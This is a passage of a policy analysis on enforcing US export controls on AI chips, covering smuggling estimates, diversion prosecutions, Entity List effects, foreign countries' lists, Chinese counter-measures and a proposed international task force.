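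The first three estimates roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the 2024 estimate, and Epoch AI's market calculation uses much of its method.

Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might ordinary bookkeeping, since importers often record where goods were made and exporters record where they are sending them. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found much less. It identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, and at least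 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the problem.

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total, including remote access, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and names remote access and smuggling as the main sources of uncertainty. If Epoch AI's median is right, smuggled chips make up about a quarter of that total. The controls have therefore let a lot of compute through, but they have probably kept China's total well below what its companies would have bought without them.

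### What prosecutions reveal

The largest case became public in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the US Department of Justice alleges that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the men's direction. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The $2.5 billion figure covers everything the company bought, so it doesn't measure proven diversion.

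Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial from 2 November, and that Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three.

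Prosecutors in this case say the defendants used non-working replicas to deceive both Super Micro's auditors and a Commerce Department inspector. Avellar and Grunewald, who discuss the case, rate data-centre visits among the best methods. They advise inspectors to check the identity of the people who meet them and to confirm that the equipment runs. The alleged role of a senior executive shows why a seller's compliance department cannot be the only safeguard.

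Other recent cases involve much smaller amounts:

- Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling in a scheme involving $160 million of H100s and H200s. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes a prosecutor who called Hao Global a shell company with almost no assets, and who described the case as the first conviction for diverting AI hardware.
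- In October 2026, US authorities announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Diario TI. The charges remain unproven.
- Taiwanese prosecutors have accused nine people of arranging unlicensed exports of 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China.

Prosecutions are a poor measure of current smuggling because they come late. The conduct alleged in the Earthmade case, for example, took place in 2023 and 2024. A rise in cases could also mean either that smuggling has increased or that investigators are catching more of it.

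### What listing does to a company

There is little good research on how Entity List designation affects the computing power of listed companies. The best-known economic study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024), covers their suppliers. It found that after the US restricted a Chinese company, that company's American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that officials had not targeted. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

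These results suggest that listing interrupts purchases, but also that sellers lose sales to lawful buyers. The results don't show whether the listed companies found other suppliers.

Huawei is the most informative case. BIS listed it in May 2019, but its revenue kept rising until 2020, partly because factories outside the United States could still make chips for it. BIS extended the restrictions to many of those foreign-made chips in 2020, and Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021. Some of that fall came from the sale of its Honor phone business. By 2024, revenue had recovered to about 97% of its 2020 level. The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports that US restrictions have not stopped the company's worldwide growth.

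The sequence suggests that a listing has little effect on a large company unless it covers foreign-made goods, and that even a strict listing becomes less effective after a few years as the company finds or builds substitutes. A smaller AI developer that cannot design its own chips would probably recover more slowly.

### Finding out which part failed

If a barred company turns up with restricted chips, investigators need to know what went wrong, because a faster listing procedure will not fix careless screening. They could work through these questions:

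1. Was the company, or an owner that counted under the rules, on the list on the date of the sale? If not, the list failed.
2. Did the seller collect the names and numbers that would have revealed the link? If not, its customer checks failed.
3. Did its software or staff recognise the listed party in that information? If not, the matching failed.
4. Did the seller go ahead after a correct match, or did somebody divert the chips after a lawful sale? If so, the failure was one of enforcement.

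The list may have failed in the case of Megaspeed, since five US agencies took so long to add it. A better customer check might have exposed Hao Global, whose money came largely from companies and individuals with ties to China. The Super Micro case, as alleged, was a failure of enforcement, because people inside the seller helped evade the checks.

None of these cases depended on a misspelt name, so better matching software would have stopped very little of the diversion that has become public. A government should therefore fund ownership checks and inspections first. But the public cases may not be representative, because a missed match goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it. To find missed matches, a regulator could run a seller's old customer files through a reference program, or place test orders under altered versions of listed names and count how many the seller stops.

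A blacklist can look more successful than it is if a listed company switches from buying smuggled chips to renting compute. Smuggling would fall, but the company would have as much compute as before, so any measure of success has to count both smuggled chips and rented compute.

### Coverage in other countries

#### Malaysia

A foreign government may support a US listing without changing its own law, as Malaysia did. On 24 November 2026, the day after BIS filed the Megaspeed listing, the trade ministry said it would send all data-centre operators in the country a notice advising them not to host or serve the seven firms. The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* reports that the ministry also promised action against anyone who had broken the law. The ministry did not say that serving a listed firm would itself be illegal.

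On the US list, BIS put PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but the ministry says the company isn't Malaysian and doesn't operate or rent a data centre there. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* describes the company as an Indonesian subsidiary. A seller in Jakarta that searched only the list's Indonesian entries would miss it.

Operators may not be able to follow the advice fully. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, the trade minister says his ministry does not yet have details of operators' China-based customers. An analyst explains that operators never had to disclose these customers and that many had signed confidentiality agreements. A company that only provides space and power may also know little about who uses its tenants' computers. The government expects to bring a data-centre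 bill to Parliament in 2027.

An earlier Malaysian rule, from July 2025, requires a permit to export or tranship high-performance US chips. A Malaysian bank quoted in The Sun Malaysia's *MITI's AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* expected no effect on data centres that use the chips in Malaysia. Because the rule covers only chips that leave the country, it could help against smuggling but not against rentals to a barred company.

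Malaysia has reasons both to cooperate and to hold back. Data centres and cloud computing made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. The US was its largest foreign investor, at about 60 billion ringgit, but China invested about 38 billion.

#### Allied governments' lists

Several allies keep their own lists. Japan's trade ministry lists foreign organisations that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction, and exporters generally need a licence to supply them unless the goods clearly won't be used for such weapons. Taiwan's list is more relevant to compute because Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, so its companies need official permission to supply them. The European Union and the United Kingdom rely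 mainly on sanctions lists. The EU applies tighter export rules to companies that support Russia's military, including some in China, but has no general equivalent of the Entity List.

These differences matter mainly for enforcement. A German reseller has to obey the Entity List when it sells H100s, but German officials have little reason to raid a company for breaking a rule that exists only in US law. German courts may not treat the breach as a crime either. A US compute list would work better if allies adopted the most important names into their own law, even if they rejected others.

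#### China's counter-measures

China can punish companies that comply. Its Unreliable Entity List, created in 2020, covers foreign companies that harm China's security or cut off Chinese firms for reasons the government considers non-commercial. China can bar listed companies from trading or investing there. Early entries were US arms makers that had sold weapons to Taiwan, but in 2025 China added ordinary companies such as the clothing group PVH and the gene-sequencing firm Illumina. It later banned Illumina from selling its sequencers in China.

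China's rules from January 2021 add a legal conflict. Chinese companies must report foreign laws that stop them from trading normally with third countries. The commerce ministry can then order people in China not to obey those laws, and a company that loses business because someone obeyed them can sue. The EU has a similar blocking law, but it covers only a few US measures, mainly on Cuba and Iran, and not the Entity List.

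These rules are a minor risk for a cloud provider with no business in China. A server maker with Chinese factories could face a US penalty if it supplies a barred company and Chinese retaliation if it refuses. It will probably obey the US because it cannot build its products without American chips, but it may give a commercial excuse for refusing and not mention the list. That would make its refusals harder for auditors to interpret.

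#### Chips the US does not control

The list also becomes less effective as buyers find good chips elsewhere. Chinese chips, particularly Huawei's, are improving, but training a model on them can take more time and engineering work, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Expansión reports, based on the companies' published data, that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

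Chinese AI developers therefore still strongly preferred American chips in 2025, and being denied them still put those developers at a disadvantage. A barred buyer outside China may find Chinese chips even less useful for now, because Chinese customers want most of the supply. That could change within a few years if China's factories expand. A government should track the price and performance of Chinese chips along with smuggling, since a company that switches to Huawei escapes the blacklist without breaking any American rule on the sale of Nvidia chips.

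### An international task force

An international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, could reduce these differences. The FATF cannot make law, but it sets standards, sends experts from member countries to assess how well each country meets them, and publishes the names of those that fall short. Banks and investors then treat those countries as risky. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being named cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

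*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) draws partly on the FATF in proposing an organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for their oversight of AI. Other countries could then restrict exports of AI hardware to any country that failed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also borrows from anti-money-laundering rules, combining customer checks with a registry of chips and later audits, but its aim is to make it possible to pause any training run above a threshold, whoever is behind it.

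Members of such a body could agree on screening standards that specify which sellers must check customers, above what size, how far to trace owners and what records to keep. Countries would have a strong reason to meet the standards, since one that failed its assessment could lose easy access to advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers. The assessments would also give the US government better evidence than a minister's assurance when it decides how many chips to license for Malaysia.

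Agreeing on the names is the harder problem. The FATF can require countries to freeze the assets of terrorists partly because the United Nations supplies a common list. No such list exists for compute, and China could veto one in the Security Council. If each country chose its own names, a Malaysian provider could pass every assessment while screening against an empty Malaysian list. China belongs to the FATF, but it is unlikely to join a body that would mainly restrict Chinese companies.

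The FATF's record also suggests that expectations should be modest. Many countries have passed the laws it asks for but enforced them weakly, and a full round of assessments takes years, during which several generations of chips would be released and replaced.

A smaller group would be more practical. It could start with the countries that design, make or host large numbers of AI chips, and adopt a short common list of buyers they all consider dangerous. Each country could add names for its own companies to check. Inspectors from one member could visit data centres in another, which would help where US officials have no authority. Taiwan would need a full seat because of its chip factories, unlike in the FATF, where it takes part only through a regional body.
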